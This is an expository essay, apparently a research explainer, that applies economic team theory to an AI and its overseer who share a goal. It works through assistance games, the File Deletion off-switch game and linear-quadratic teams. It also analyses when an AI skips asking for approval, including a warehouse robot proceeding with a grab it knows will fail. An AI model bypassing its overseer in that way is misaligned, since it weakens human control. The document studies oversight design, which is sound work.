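# How much coordination failure remains when an AI and its overseer share goals exactly

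## What does it mean for an AI and its overseer to share a goal exactly?

Team theory is the branch of economics that studies groups whose members want the same thing but have different information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed most of it between the 1950s and the early 1970s to work out how an organisation should divide up information and decisions among such members. An AI system and its overseer, the human who can approve its actions, stop it or direct it, face a version of the same problem. Even if they share a goal exactly, each will have information that the other lacks, and they can do badly for that reason alone.

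*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She goes first and makes two items. The robot watches her, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Its payoff is the same as hers.

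Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot assumes she is acting this way, so it concludes that $\theta$ is below one half, estimates it at about a quarter (if it began with no opinion), and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each instead, worth 0.02 less, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. Although neither works against the other, the pair gets 46.92 when it could have had 51.

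### Actions, information and goals

People in an organisation typically control different actions, base their decisions on different information, and have different goals (Ui, 2008, *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*). Marschak and Radner thought that some of the interesting features of organisations come only from the differences in actions and information, so they removed the difference in goals. The result is a team, meaning two or more agents who share a common payoff but control different actions and hold different information.

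Assuming a common goal was partly a convenience. Ui calls it a technical requirement that makes the model tractable, and Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented the team as a first step towards a theory of organisation. The assumption also removes the problem of incentives. In a 1973 paper on incentives, Groves pointed out that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because it has no conflict of interest, so nobody needs a bonus or a threat to follow the best rule. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, pictured a systems engineer who has a set of computers and some channels of limited capacity, and who programs the computers so that the whole system does as well as it can. The computers represent the managers in their model. This analogy kept incentives out of the discussion in 1972, and it is literally true of one member when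 the team is an AI and its overseer.

The *state*, written $\omega$, is everything that affects the payoff and that someone might be unsure of. It is drawn from a probability distribution, and the agents have a *common prior* if they both start from that distribution. Each agent then receives an *observation*, $y_H$ for the human and $y_A$ for the AI, which may be noisy or leave out most of the state. The *information structure* specifies who observes what and how those observations depend on the state. A *decision rule*, or policy, assigns an action to everything an agent might observe. For example, part of the AI's rule might be to take the action "make 90 staples" if the human makes two staples, and "make 50 of each" if she makes one of each.

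Finally, a *common payoff* is a single number $u(a_H, a_A, \omega)$, determined by both actions and the state, whose average both agents try to maximize. Two partners who both prefer more profit to less are not a team if one minds risk more than the other, because they will disagree about some gambles.

For a pair of decision rules $\delta_H$ and $\delta_A$, the expected payoff is

$$V(\delta_H, \delta_A) = E\big[u(\delta_H(y_H),\ \delta_A(y_A),\ \omega)\big].$$

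### The pooled optimum and the team optimum

Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, describes the team problem as the choice of all the rules jointly and in advance, under a constraint that he calls informational feasibility: a decision cannot depend on more than its maker knows. The best expected payoff under that constraint is the *team optimum*,

$$V_T = \max_{\delta_H,\, \delta_A} V(\delta_H, \delta_A).$$

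Lift the constraint, so that both agents can act on everything that either of them observes, and the best expected payoff is the *pooled optimum*,

$$V_P = E\Big[\max_{a_H,\, a_A} E\big[u(a_H, a_A, \omega) \mid y_H, y_A\big]\Big].$$

The pooled optimum is never below the team optimum, because a human and an AI who see both observations can still ignore each other's. Every pair of rules they could use before pooling is therefore still available, and adding options cannot make the best one worse. The two optima are equal when some best pooled plan has each agent act on its own observation alone.

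In Arrow's example, several managers each control the stock of one resource. A joint product takes one unit of every resource per unit of output, and anything a manager holds back has a lower value in some other use. If all the managers knew all the stocks, each would send exactly as much as the scarcest resource allowed, and nothing would be wasted. But each knows only his or her own stock. Arrow shows that the best rule is then for each manager to send everything up to a fixed amount, the same for every manager, and divert the rest. Under this rule, managers sometimes hold back stock that the others could have matched and sometimes send stock that the others cannot match.

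For example, suppose two resources have independent stocks, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a diverted unit is worth a quarter. Under Arrow's condition for the optimum, the ceiling is one half. The managers then expect 0.354, compared with 0.417 if they had full knowledge. They lose 15 per cent even though they agree completely and follow the best rules available to them.

### Three losses

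The gap between the pooled optimum and the team optimum is the *information loss*. Groves and Radner measured a similar quantity, the value of communication, which is the expected payoff under some scheme of messages minus the expected payoff without messages.

Real pairs may also fail to reach the team optimum. The *convention loss* is the team optimum minus what a pair with a shared goal gets from the rules it actually follows. The *misalignment loss* is how much the overseer's expected payoff falls when the AI's goal changes but the information structure stays the same.

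All three appear in the paperclip game. Suppose every value of $\theta$ is equally likely. Under the best pair of rules, the human makes one of each when $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and two of her favourite otherwise. The robot copies this pattern on its larger scale. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| Situation | Expected payoff to the human |
|---|---|
| Both know $\theta$ (pooled optimum) | 69.28 |
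| Only the human knows $\theta$, best pair of rules (team optimum) | 69.27 |
| The human acts as if alone, and the robot reads her that way | 69.00 |
| The robot values only paperclips | 46.50 |

The information loss is only about 0.006. The convention loss is 0.27, and the misalignment loss, measured from the team optimum, is nearly 23. This ranking doesn't hold in general. If the robot could not see what the human makes, its best option would be to make 50 of each every time. The team optimum would drop to 51.5 and the information loss would rise to almost 18, even though nobody's goal had changed. A robot that cares only about paperclips is also an extreme case, and the loss from a slight difference in goals needs a separate analysis.

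The convention loss, perhaps the least familiar of the three, arises because an action has no fixed meaning. One of each is a clear message if the robot knows that the human uses it as one, but the human gains nothing from sending it to a robot that will misread it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that what the robot should believe after seeing an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with different preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$.

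Experiments tend to measure the information loss and the convention loss together. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language models legal, financial, medical and software problems, each with a minimal set of facts that determines the answer. When they split those facts among several models instead of giving them all to one, the success rate fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The models could exchange messages, so a better way of communicating would presumably have recovered some of that loss, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

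### When only the overseer knows the goal

The paperclip game counts as one with a shared goal even though the robot does not know what the human wants. The idea comes from team theory, in which members share a payoff but have different information. Marschak published his paper on teams in 1955. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) followed as a discussion paper, and its 1962 journal version, under Radner's name, gave conditions under which rules that pass a simple test, member by member, are the best for the whole team. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) gathered the theory into a book. Economists then turned to principal–agent theory, the study of how an employer can motivate an employee who has different interests, and Ui reports that team theory saw limited use for more than a decade before interest revived. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used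 a model with a common payoff and divided information to study how a machine should serve a human whose wishes it does not know. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*.

An assistance game is a model in which a human and an AI maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is. In the 2016 version, each game starts with a randomly drawn situation and parameter $\theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both know the distribution it came from. At each step, both see the current situation $s$, choose their actions $a_H$ (human) and $a_R$ (AI), and receive the same reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. Later versions vary what the AI sees. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the AI sees the reward after each round, but without $\theta$ it cannot tell what reward a different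 action would have produced.

In team theory, $\theta$ is part of the state. Both agents have the same payoff function, which maps actions, situation and $\theta$ to a number, but the human has better information about $\theta$. An AI can therefore share its overseer's goal exactly without knowing what she wants. Its ignorance is an information problem, like not knowing the stock in another manager's warehouse, and any resulting loss of payoff is part of the information loss or the convention loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a human in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. The robot's objective should be that she gets what she wants, not that it gets coffee itself. That objective stays fixed while the robot's estimate of her wants improves.

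They also claim that misalignment in AI, unlike in economics, arises entirely from this asymmetry of information, because if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. This does not follow from the definition of an assistance game. The claim also assumes that a designer can install any objective she can specify, and there is reason to doubt that. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, argues that it is a mistake to equate a machine-learning system's incentives with the objective its designers optimised it for, and notes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness without making it their motive. If he is right, some AIs will have goals of their own that no amount of information about $\theta$ corrects, and the misalignment loss does not reduce to the other two.

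*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a person may not have a utility function at all, which is a different problem from not knowing which one she has. If some of her values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true $\theta$ to learn. The mathematics of teams still holds, since it only covers what follows from a common payoff. But for that overseer, neither "exactly the same goal" nor a loss measured in her payoff would have a clear meaning.

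### How this differs from "aligned"

Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what she wants. This definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. In everyday use, "aligned" often also means that the AI understood the request, did no damage and left the user happy with the result. By that broader standard, the robot with its 90 staples is misaligned. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who believes that his employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, when in fact she prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because he is trying to do what she wants, whatever that turns out to be, even though he is wrong about which fruit she prefers.

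Exact goal sharing classifies the apples case the same way, but it requires more than trying to do what the overseer wants. An employee who follows instructions for a salary may sincerely try to do what the employer wants and still have other goals. An AI that shares its overseer's goal exactly, as members of a team do, attaches the same value as the overseer to every outcome in every state. Probably no real system meets this condition, but it is useful because any failure that remains under it cannot be caused by differing goals.

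### What exact sharing leaves open

An AI and its overseer can share a goal exactly and still have different information. In the 2016 model, the human is better informed than the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AIs may well have large amounts of private information, through faster computation or more sensors, and studies games in which each side may know something the other doesn't.

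Two agents can value every outcome identically and still disagree about which rules are best, because they start from different prior probabilities. Team theory usually rules this out by separately assuming a common prior.

Even if the human and the AI agree on a prior, they may not agree on a convention. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistance game can have several optimal pairs of policies, since there may be more than one good way to communicate. Suppose one pair uses a red light for "stop" and a green light for "go", and another pair does the reverse. Each pair works perfectly, but a human following the first and an AI following the second will get every case wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this coordination problem in 2016 and left it to future work.

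The agents may also be unable to work out the best rules. When $\theta$ is the only private information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding an optimal pair of rules reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, which is still hard but far easier than the general case. If the AI also has private observations, this reduction is not available in general, and the standard algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

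## How much can be lost in a small game with one shared payoff?

In the paperclip game, only the human has private information. In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game, the AI and its overseer each know something the other needs. The game is small enough to work out completely.

The game extends a simpler model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot can carry out an action at once, propose it and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The human in that model knows what the action is worth to her, so the robot loses nothing by waiting if she decides rationally. Garber and colleagues kept the three options but gave the AI private information of its own.

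### The game

A user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and she knows which, but the AI doesn't. The AI has obtained code for the job from another AI agent and has checked whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The user doesn't know which kind it is. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely.

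Legacy code on version 1.0 deletes the files, for a payoff of 3. Modern code on version 2.0 deletes them faster, for a payoff of 5. Modern code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails to delete the files but does no damage, for a payoff of −1. If the code never runs, the payoff is 0. The user and the AI both receive the same payoff.

The AI can run the code, stop, or ask the user, who is its overseer, and wait for her to approve or refuse. Asking does not reduce the shared payoff, but the AI cannot attach a message, so the overseer learns only that it has asked.

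The AI has nine possible decision rules, because it picks one of three actions for each of the two types of code. The overseer has four, because she can approve or refuse each of the two versions. That makes 36 pairs of rules, few enough to check by hand.

### The best they can do

If both knew the version and the code type, the code would run exactly when the two matched. The pooled optimum is therefore (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

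No pair of rules achieves this. The right decision depends on the version for both legacy and modern code, so the AI would have to ask every time, and the overseer would learn nothing from its requests. On version 1.0, she would need to approve legacy code and refuse modern code without being able to tell them apart.

The pair must therefore make the wrong decision in at least one of the four states, and the best plan makes only the mistake with the smallest loss. Running legacy code on version 2.0 lowers the payoff by 1 compared with not running it, failing to run legacy code on version 1.0 lowers it by 3, and either mistake with modern code lowers it by 5. A plan that makes only the first mistake loses 1 in a quarter of cases, so its expected payoff is 2 − 1/4 = 7/4.

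Such a plan exists. The AI runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, and the overseer approves only on version 2.0. Legacy code yields a payoff of 3 or −1, and modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of rules, so the team optimum is 7/4 and the information loss is 1/4.

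In this plan, the AI's request gives the overseer the decision and, if she knows the AI's rule, lets her infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a form of implicit communication that can carry one bit.

In this game, an AI with exactly the overseer's goal does better by asking selectively than by always asking or never asking, though that is not true of every game. If the AI always asks, the overseer refuses on version 1.0, where she faces an even chance of 3 or −5, and approves on version 2.0, where she faces an even chance of −1 or 5. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI never asks, it runs legacy code, which is worth 1 on average, and may as well stop on modern code, which is worth 0 on average. The expected payoff is then 1/2.

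### A worse plan that neither would leave

Now suppose the AI asks about legacy code and stops when it has modern code, and the overseer approves only on version 1.0. The code then runs only when it is legacy code and the version is 1.0, so the expected payoff is 3/4, less than half the team optimum. Yet neither agent can do better by changing only its own rule.

The overseer knows that the AI asks only about legacy code. She should approve on version 1.0, where approving brings a payoff of 3, and refuse on version 2.0, where approving brings −1. Any other rule would make the pair worse off.

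The AI knows that she approves only on version 1.0. If it asks about legacy code, it gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Running the code without asking would average 1, and stopping would give 0. If it asked about modern code, she would approve exactly when the code would crash the computer, for an average of −2.5. Running modern code without asking averages 0, the same as stopping, so the AI wouldn't gain by doing that either.

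A pair of rules is a *person-by-person optimum* if neither agent can improve the pair by changing only its own rule. When the agents have a common payoff, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, point out that every team optimum is a person-by-person optimum, but a person-by-person optimum need not be a team optimum.

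The File Deletion Game has seven person-by-person optima, one of which is the team optimum. Two others, the pair just described and a variant in which the AI runs modern code instead of stopping, are worth 3/4. The remaining four are worth 1/2, and in all of them the AI never asks. For example, if the overseer would refuse everything, the AI gains nothing by asking, and because it never asks, she gains nothing by changing how she would answer.

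### When the conventions do not match

So there are two sensible conventions about what a request means. Under the *modern convention*, the AI asks only about modern code and the overseer approves only on version 2.0. Under the *legacy convention*, the AI asks only about legacy code and she approves only on version 1.0. They do much worse if they follow different conventions.

Suppose the AI follows the modern convention and the overseer follows the legacy one. The AI runs legacy code without asking, for a payoff of 3 or −1. It asks before running modern code, but the overseer takes the request to mean that the code is legacy. She therefore approves it on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer for a payoff of −5, and refuses it on version 2.0, where it would have worked, for a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 − 5 + 0)/4 = −3/4.

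In the opposite case, the AI asks about legacy code and the overseer assumes it is modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails. The AI stops on modern code, so nothing succeeds, and the expected payoff is −1/4.

The table gives the payoff in each state under each plan. The expected payoff is the sum of the four divided by 4.

| Plan | 1.0, legacy | 1.0, modern | 2.0, legacy | 2.0, modern | Expected payoff |
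|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents know everything (pooled optimum) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Both follow the modern convention (team optimum) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 7/4 |
| The AI always asks, and the overseer approves only on 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both follow the legacy convention | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| The AI decides alone | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The AI follows the legacy convention, the overseer the modern one | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1/4 |
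| The AI follows the modern convention, the overseer the legacy one | 3 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −3/4 |

Garber and colleagues give the values 7/4 and 1. The others are computed here from their payoffs.

Divided information lowers this pair's payoff by 1/4. Settling on the legacy convention lowers it by a further 1, and the two mismatches lower it by 2 and 5/2, which are eight and ten times the information loss. Both mismatches also leave the user worse off than if she had no AI and left her files alone. The AI has exactly the same goal as the user, although an observer who saw the computer crash after she approved the code might well suspect otherwise.

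The information loss is small partly because the unavoidable mistake does little harm. If legacy code did more harm on version 2.0, the information loss would grow until the harm reached 3. Beyond that, the pair would do at least as well by never running legacy code, so the information loss would stay at 3/4. The loss from a mismatch would still be at least 2. It is so large because the overseer draws the wrong conclusion from the request, rather than just missing the information in it, and approves the code in exactly the cases where it fails.

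Other games can reverse this ranking, as the paperclip game did when the robot could not see what the human made.

### An AI that is unsure of the convention

Even a small chance of a mismatch can matter. Suppose the AI follows the modern convention and the overseer follows the legacy one with probability $p$. The expected convention loss is then $\tfrac{5}{2}p$. At $p = 0.1$, this equals the information loss, which is the payoff lost because neither agent can see what the other sees.

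If the AI knows $p$, it can choose when to ask. Asking about modern code yields an average of 2.5 if the overseer follows the modern convention and −2.5 if she follows the legacy one, so it is worth doing only if $p$ is below 1/2. Asking about legacy code beats running it only if $p$ is above 3/4. Between those values, the AI does best by not asking. It runs legacy code, stops on modern code, and gets 1/2 whichever convention she follows. An observer might think the AI is avoiding oversight, but its only reason for not asking is that it can't tell how the overseer would interpret a request.

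### Finding the better convention

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a game has several Nash equilibria, theory alone does not predict which one the players will reach. The players need a focal point, something that makes one equilibrium stand out. In the File Deletion Game, the obvious candidate is the payoff, because only one pair of rules is worth 7/4. Two agents who can both work this out, and who each trust the other to do so, will choose matching rules without talking.

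Even if both agents can calculate the optimal rules, they may fail to coordinate when there is more than one optimal pair. Garber and colleagues give another game, in which the overseer and the AI each see a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting pays 2 if their numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. In one optimal pair of rules, the AI acts at once on a 1 and asks on a 2, and the overseer approves only if her own number is 1. The other optimal pair is the same with 1 and 2 swapped. Each pair is worth 3/4, compared with a pooled optimum of 1. If the AI follows one pair and the overseer the other, their expected payoff is 0. Since the two pairs are mirror images, the agents can't choose between them by reasoning about payoffs. They need a prior agreement or a shared habit, such as preferring the lower number.

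Trial and error can also fail. Iterated best response, a common procedure, holds one agent's rule fixed, finds the other's best reply, and then swaps roles until nothing changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention it as an approximate method for assistance games in which only the human has private information. In the File Deletion Game, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the AI begins by always asking, the overseer's best reply is to approve only on version 2.0. The AI's best reply is then to run legacy code without asking, and the pair reaches the team optimum. But if the overseer begins by approving only on version 1.0, the procedure gets stuck at 3/4.

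A little experimentation would not move the pair off the legacy convention. Suppose both follow it and the AI starts asking about modern code some of the time. On version 2.0 the overseer should keep refusing until the AI asks about more than a fifth of the modern code it gets. By then the extra crashes on version 1.0 will have cut the expected payoff from 3/4 to 1/2, so a learner that accepts only improvements will not get that far. Switching directly to the better convention works only if both agents switch together, because the expected payoff becomes negative if either switches alone.

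Agents who interact many times have more ways to coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies repeated games in which the human has all the private information. In its solution, the human rarely changes her rule, so the assistant has time to adapt to it. The guaranteed rate of learning improves if the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her use a particular sequence of actions to tell the assistant which rule to adopt.

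### An overseer who reads nothing into a request

Garber and colleagues consider an overseer who decides from her own observation alone and ignores that the AI chose to ask. They think this is a more realistic model of a person with limited time and attention, and cite experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about each other.

In the File Deletion Game, this overseer causes no loss of payoff. The code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves only on version 2.0. That happens to be her part of the modern convention. An AI that knows her rule can play its own part, and together they get the full 7/4.

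A small change to the payoffs shows that this is luck. Suppose a crash loses the pair 2 instead of 5. The team optimum is still 7/4, with the same rules. But the code is now worth 1/2 on average on version 1.0, so an overseer who ignores the meaning of a request approves it there too. She then approves everything, so asking her is pointless. The best the AI can do is let all the code run, which is worth 5/4, so making the crash less harmful has left the pair worse off by 1/2.

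*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a warehouse example of a similar failure. A robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, and only the robot can detect whether the shelf bracket is sound. To the operator, the grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is not. The robot can go ahead or ask her first, but asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot also doesn't know her priorities. She would want to stop a dangerous grab, but the robot thinks there is an even chance that she wouldn't.

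An operator who infers nothing from the request values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it proceed. The robot can predict that asking would reduce the shared payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask, and it goes ahead even when it knows that the shelf will collapse. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when the bracket is unsound, she would stop it. Tong calculates that the pair would then gain 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average.

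That 96 is a convention loss, and Tong's figures also let us estimate the information loss. Even under the best rules, the robot sometimes loses 100 by asking an operator who would not want to stop it. This happens in 15 per cent of cases, for an average loss of 15, which is less than a sixth of the convention loss.

The failure also depends on the danger being fairly rare. If the chance of an unsound bracket were above about 34 per cent, the operator would expect the grab to do more harm than good and would stop it whenever the robot asked. Below that level, she has reason to stop it only if the request itself is evidence of danger. Tong therefore suggests designing the interface so that operators can treat a request as a credible warning, or keeping requests rare enough to be informative.

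## Which rules should each follow when neither sees everything?

The File Deletion Game has only 36 pairs of rules, so anyone can find the best pair by checking them all. But many joint decisions are about amounts, such as how much to spend or when to start. An agent that picks a number in response to another number has infinitely many possible rules, so nobody can check every pair. Radner's 1962 theorem, from the journal version of Radner and Marschak's paper, shows that for a large class of problems it is enough to test each agent's rule separately.

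### Radner's theorem

The test is a first-order condition. Suppose the AI has made its observation and is about to act on its rule. Nudging the action up or down would change the payoff by an amount that depends on the state and on the overseer's action, and the AI may know neither. Its rule passes if the effect of a small nudge is zero on average, given what the AI has observed:

$$E\left[\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_A}\ \Big|\ y_A\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y_A,$$

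with the derivative evaluated at the actions that the two rules prescribe. The overseer's rule has to pass the same test with $a_H$ and $y_H$. Radner called a pair that passes both tests *stationary*.

As Ui restates the theorem, a stationary pair is a team optimum if three conditions hold:

- In almost every state, the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of the two actions together. Concave means that the average of any two action pairs is worth at least the average of their payoffs.
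- The expected payoff has an upper bound.
- The expected payoff is *locally finite* at the pair: it is finite there, and it stays finite after any small enough step towards another pair of rules with a finite expected payoff.

The theorem also assumes that neither agent's action can affect what the other sees. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, call this a static team and point out that without this condition even a quadratic payoff may stop being concave in the agents' rules.

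The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\delta^*$ be the stationary pair and $\delta$ any other pair. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so in each state the payoff from $\delta$ is at most

$$u(\delta^*) + \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_H}\,(\delta_H - \delta_H^*) + \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_A}\,(\delta_A - \delta_A^*).$$

We now average over all states. The change in the AI's action, $\delta_A - \delta_A^*$, depends only on $y_A$. For each value of $y_A$, the first-order condition makes the average of $\partial u/\partial a_A$ zero, so the last term averages to zero, and so does the overseer's term. The expected payoff from $\delta$ is therefore no higher than that from $\delta^*$.

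Local finiteness ensures that these averages exist, but *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls it restrictive and notes that the theorem fails in some applications because of it. Speyer, Marcus and Krainak had difficulty with the condition in *A Decentralized Team Decision Problem with an Exponential Cost Criterion* (1980), which studies a team whose cost is the exponential of a quadratic function and so penalizes large errors very heavily. They found linear rules that satisfy the first-order conditions, but could verify local finiteness only when comparing those rules with other linear ones. In one of their two-member examples, no linear rule met all their conditions once a weight in the cost reached 3, because the expected cost was no longer finite. In 1982 the same three researchers replaced local finiteness with a weaker condition. Yüksel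 and Saldi present a version of it in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016), which requires only that the products in the proof, marginal cost times change of action, have finite averages for every alternative pair with a finite expected cost.

### Why a concave payoff has no bad conventions

The File Deletion Game has two conventions, a legacy one worth 3/4 and a modern one worth 7/4. If each agent independently tossed a coin to choose between them, the four combinations would be equally likely and the expected payoff would be 3/8, lower than under either convention.

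When the payoff is concave and some other pair of rules is better, the agents can raise the payoff by moving a little way towards that pair. If the payoff is also differentiable, at least one agent can raise it alone, because the effect of a small joint move is the sum of the effects of the two separate moves. So a pair of rules that neither agent can improve alone is the best pair.

The payoff has to be concave in both actions together, not just in each one separately. For example, $u = 3xy - x^2 - y^2$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, is concave in $x$ for any fixed $y$ and in $y$ for any fixed $x$. If both agents choose 0, they get 0, and neither can gain by changing its action alone. But if both choose 1, they get 1.

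Differentiability matters too. The payoff for Arrow's resource managers is concave, but it has a kink wherever the two amounts sent are equal, because an extra unit from one manager is useless unless the other matches it. In the example with two stocks, the best ceiling yields 0.354, but working out each manager's best reply shows that any common ceiling from 0 to three quarters is a person-by-person optimum. At a ceiling of 0, both managers send nothing and expect only 0.25, yet neither can do better by sending something alone because the other wouldn't match it.

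Even when every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum, there may be several of them. Suppose two agents each choose a number and all that matters is that the numbers agree, so the payoff is $-(x-y)^2$, which is concave and differentiable. Always choosing 0 is a perfect convention and so is always choosing 10, but if one agent follows the first and the other follows the second, they lose 100. *Strict* concavity, under which the average of two different action pairs is worth more than the average of their payoffs, makes the team optimum unique, as Yüksel and Saldi note. Two agents who can each work it out then have only one optimal convention to follow, though they may still incur a convention loss if one of them works it out wrongly.

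An overseer who can only approve or refuse is outside the theorem, because there is nothing halfway between the two.

### Quadratic payoffs and normal signals

Radner got further with a strictly concave quadratic payoff that has constant coefficients on the squares and products of the actions. If the observations and the other unknowns in the payoff are jointly normal, exactly one pair of rules is optimal. Both rules are linear, meaning each action is a constant plus fixed multiples of what the agent observes.

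Ho and Chu derive this by substituting linear rules into the first-order conditions. With normal variables, an agent's best estimate of anything it can't see is a linear function of what it can see, so if its partner's rule is linear, its estimate of the partner's action is too. The conditions then become simultaneous equations for the coefficients, with one solution. Because the payoff is strictly concave, that solution is better than every other pair of rules, including nonlinear ones.

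### A delivery and the staff to unload it

Suppose an AI schedules a delivery and its overseer schedules the staff who will unload it. Let $x$ be the delivery time and $y$ the time the staff arrive, both in hours after the usual time. The AI sees the traffic, which determines the best delivery time, $\theta_A$. The overseer sees the staff rota, which determines the best time for the staff, $\theta_H$. The pair loses

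$$(x-\theta_A)^2 + (y-\theta_H)^2 + k(x-y)^2,$$

where $k$ measures how costly it is for the two times to differ. The payoff is minus this amount. Both agents count all three terms in full, so the overseer minds a badly timed delivery as much as the AI does. (An AI with a slightly different ideal $x$ would add a loss of another kind.) Assume that $\theta_A$ and $\theta_H$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The derivations and figures below are worked here from the first-order conditions.

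If each agent sees only its own $\theta$, those conditions are

$$(1+k)\,x = \theta_A + k\,E[y \mid \theta_A], \qquad (1+k)\,y = \theta_H + k\,E[x \mid \theta_H].$$

Because the signals are independent, the traffic carries no information about the rota, and $E[y \mid \theta_A]$ is just the average of $y$. Averaging both equations shows that the average of $x$ and the average of $y$ must be 0. The optimal rules are therefore

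$$x = \frac{\theta_A}{1+k}, \qquad y = \frac{\theta_H}{1+k}.$$

If $k = 1$ and traffic makes an hour's delay ideal, the AI should delay the delivery by only half an hour, because the staff will not know to come later. The two timing errors together add $2\sigma^2k^2/(1+k)^2$ to the expected loss and the mismatch adds $2\sigma^2k/(1+k)^2$, for a total of $2\sigma^2k/(1+k)$.

With pooled information, both agents know $\theta_A$ and $\theta_H$. Solving the same equations without the averages yields

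$$x = \frac{(1+k)\,\theta_A + k\,\theta_H}{1+2k}, \qquad y = \frac{k\,\theta_A + (1+k)\,\theta_H}{1+2k},$$

and an expected loss of $2\sigma^2k/(1+2k)$. The information loss is the difference between the two:

$$\frac{2\sigma^2k}{1+k} - \frac{2\sigma^2k}{1+2k} = \frac{2\sigma^2k^2}{(1+k)(1+2k)}.$$

With $k = \sigma^2 = 1$, the pair loses 1 under the best separate rules and 2/3 with pooled information, so the information loss is 1/3.

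This derivation requires independence but not normality, because independence alone makes the partner's average action the same whatever an agent observes. Normality matters when the signals are correlated. With a correlation of $\rho$, the AI's best estimate of $\theta_H$ is $\rho\theta_A$, and its optimal rule becomes $x = \theta_A/(1+k(1-\rho))$. The AI can follow its own signal more closely because the overseer's signal tends to move her the same way. At $k = \sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$, the pair loses 2/3 under the best separate rules and 1/3 with pooled information. The information loss is still 1/3, even though each agent now knows something about what the other sees.

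### Information loss needs actions that interact

When $k = 0$, the agents' actions don't interact, so the information loss is zero. The AI sets $x = \theta_A$ and the overseer sets $y = \theta_H$. As before, neither sees the other's signal, but seeing it wouldn't change what either does.

When the interaction $k$ is small, the information loss is roughly $2\sigma^2k^2$, so halving $k$ cuts the loss to about a quarter. At $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the information loss is 0.015, or about 8 per cent of the pair's expected loss.

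As $k$ grows, the information loss approaches $\sigma^2$. If the two must match almost exactly and cannot communicate, each has to stay close to the usual time and ignore most of what it sees, so their total loss is nearly $2\sigma^2$. If they pooled their information, both could choose the average of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_H$, and the total loss would be about $\sigma^2$.

The principle holds only if each agent sees whatever affects its own part of the payoff. If the AI saw the rota and the overseer saw the traffic, they would lose $2\sigma^2$ even at $k = 0$, entirely because they lacked information. The paperclip game has the same problem when the robot can't see what the human makes. The human's items and the robot's items don't interact, but the human knows which kind the robot should make.

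### Plugging in one's own estimates

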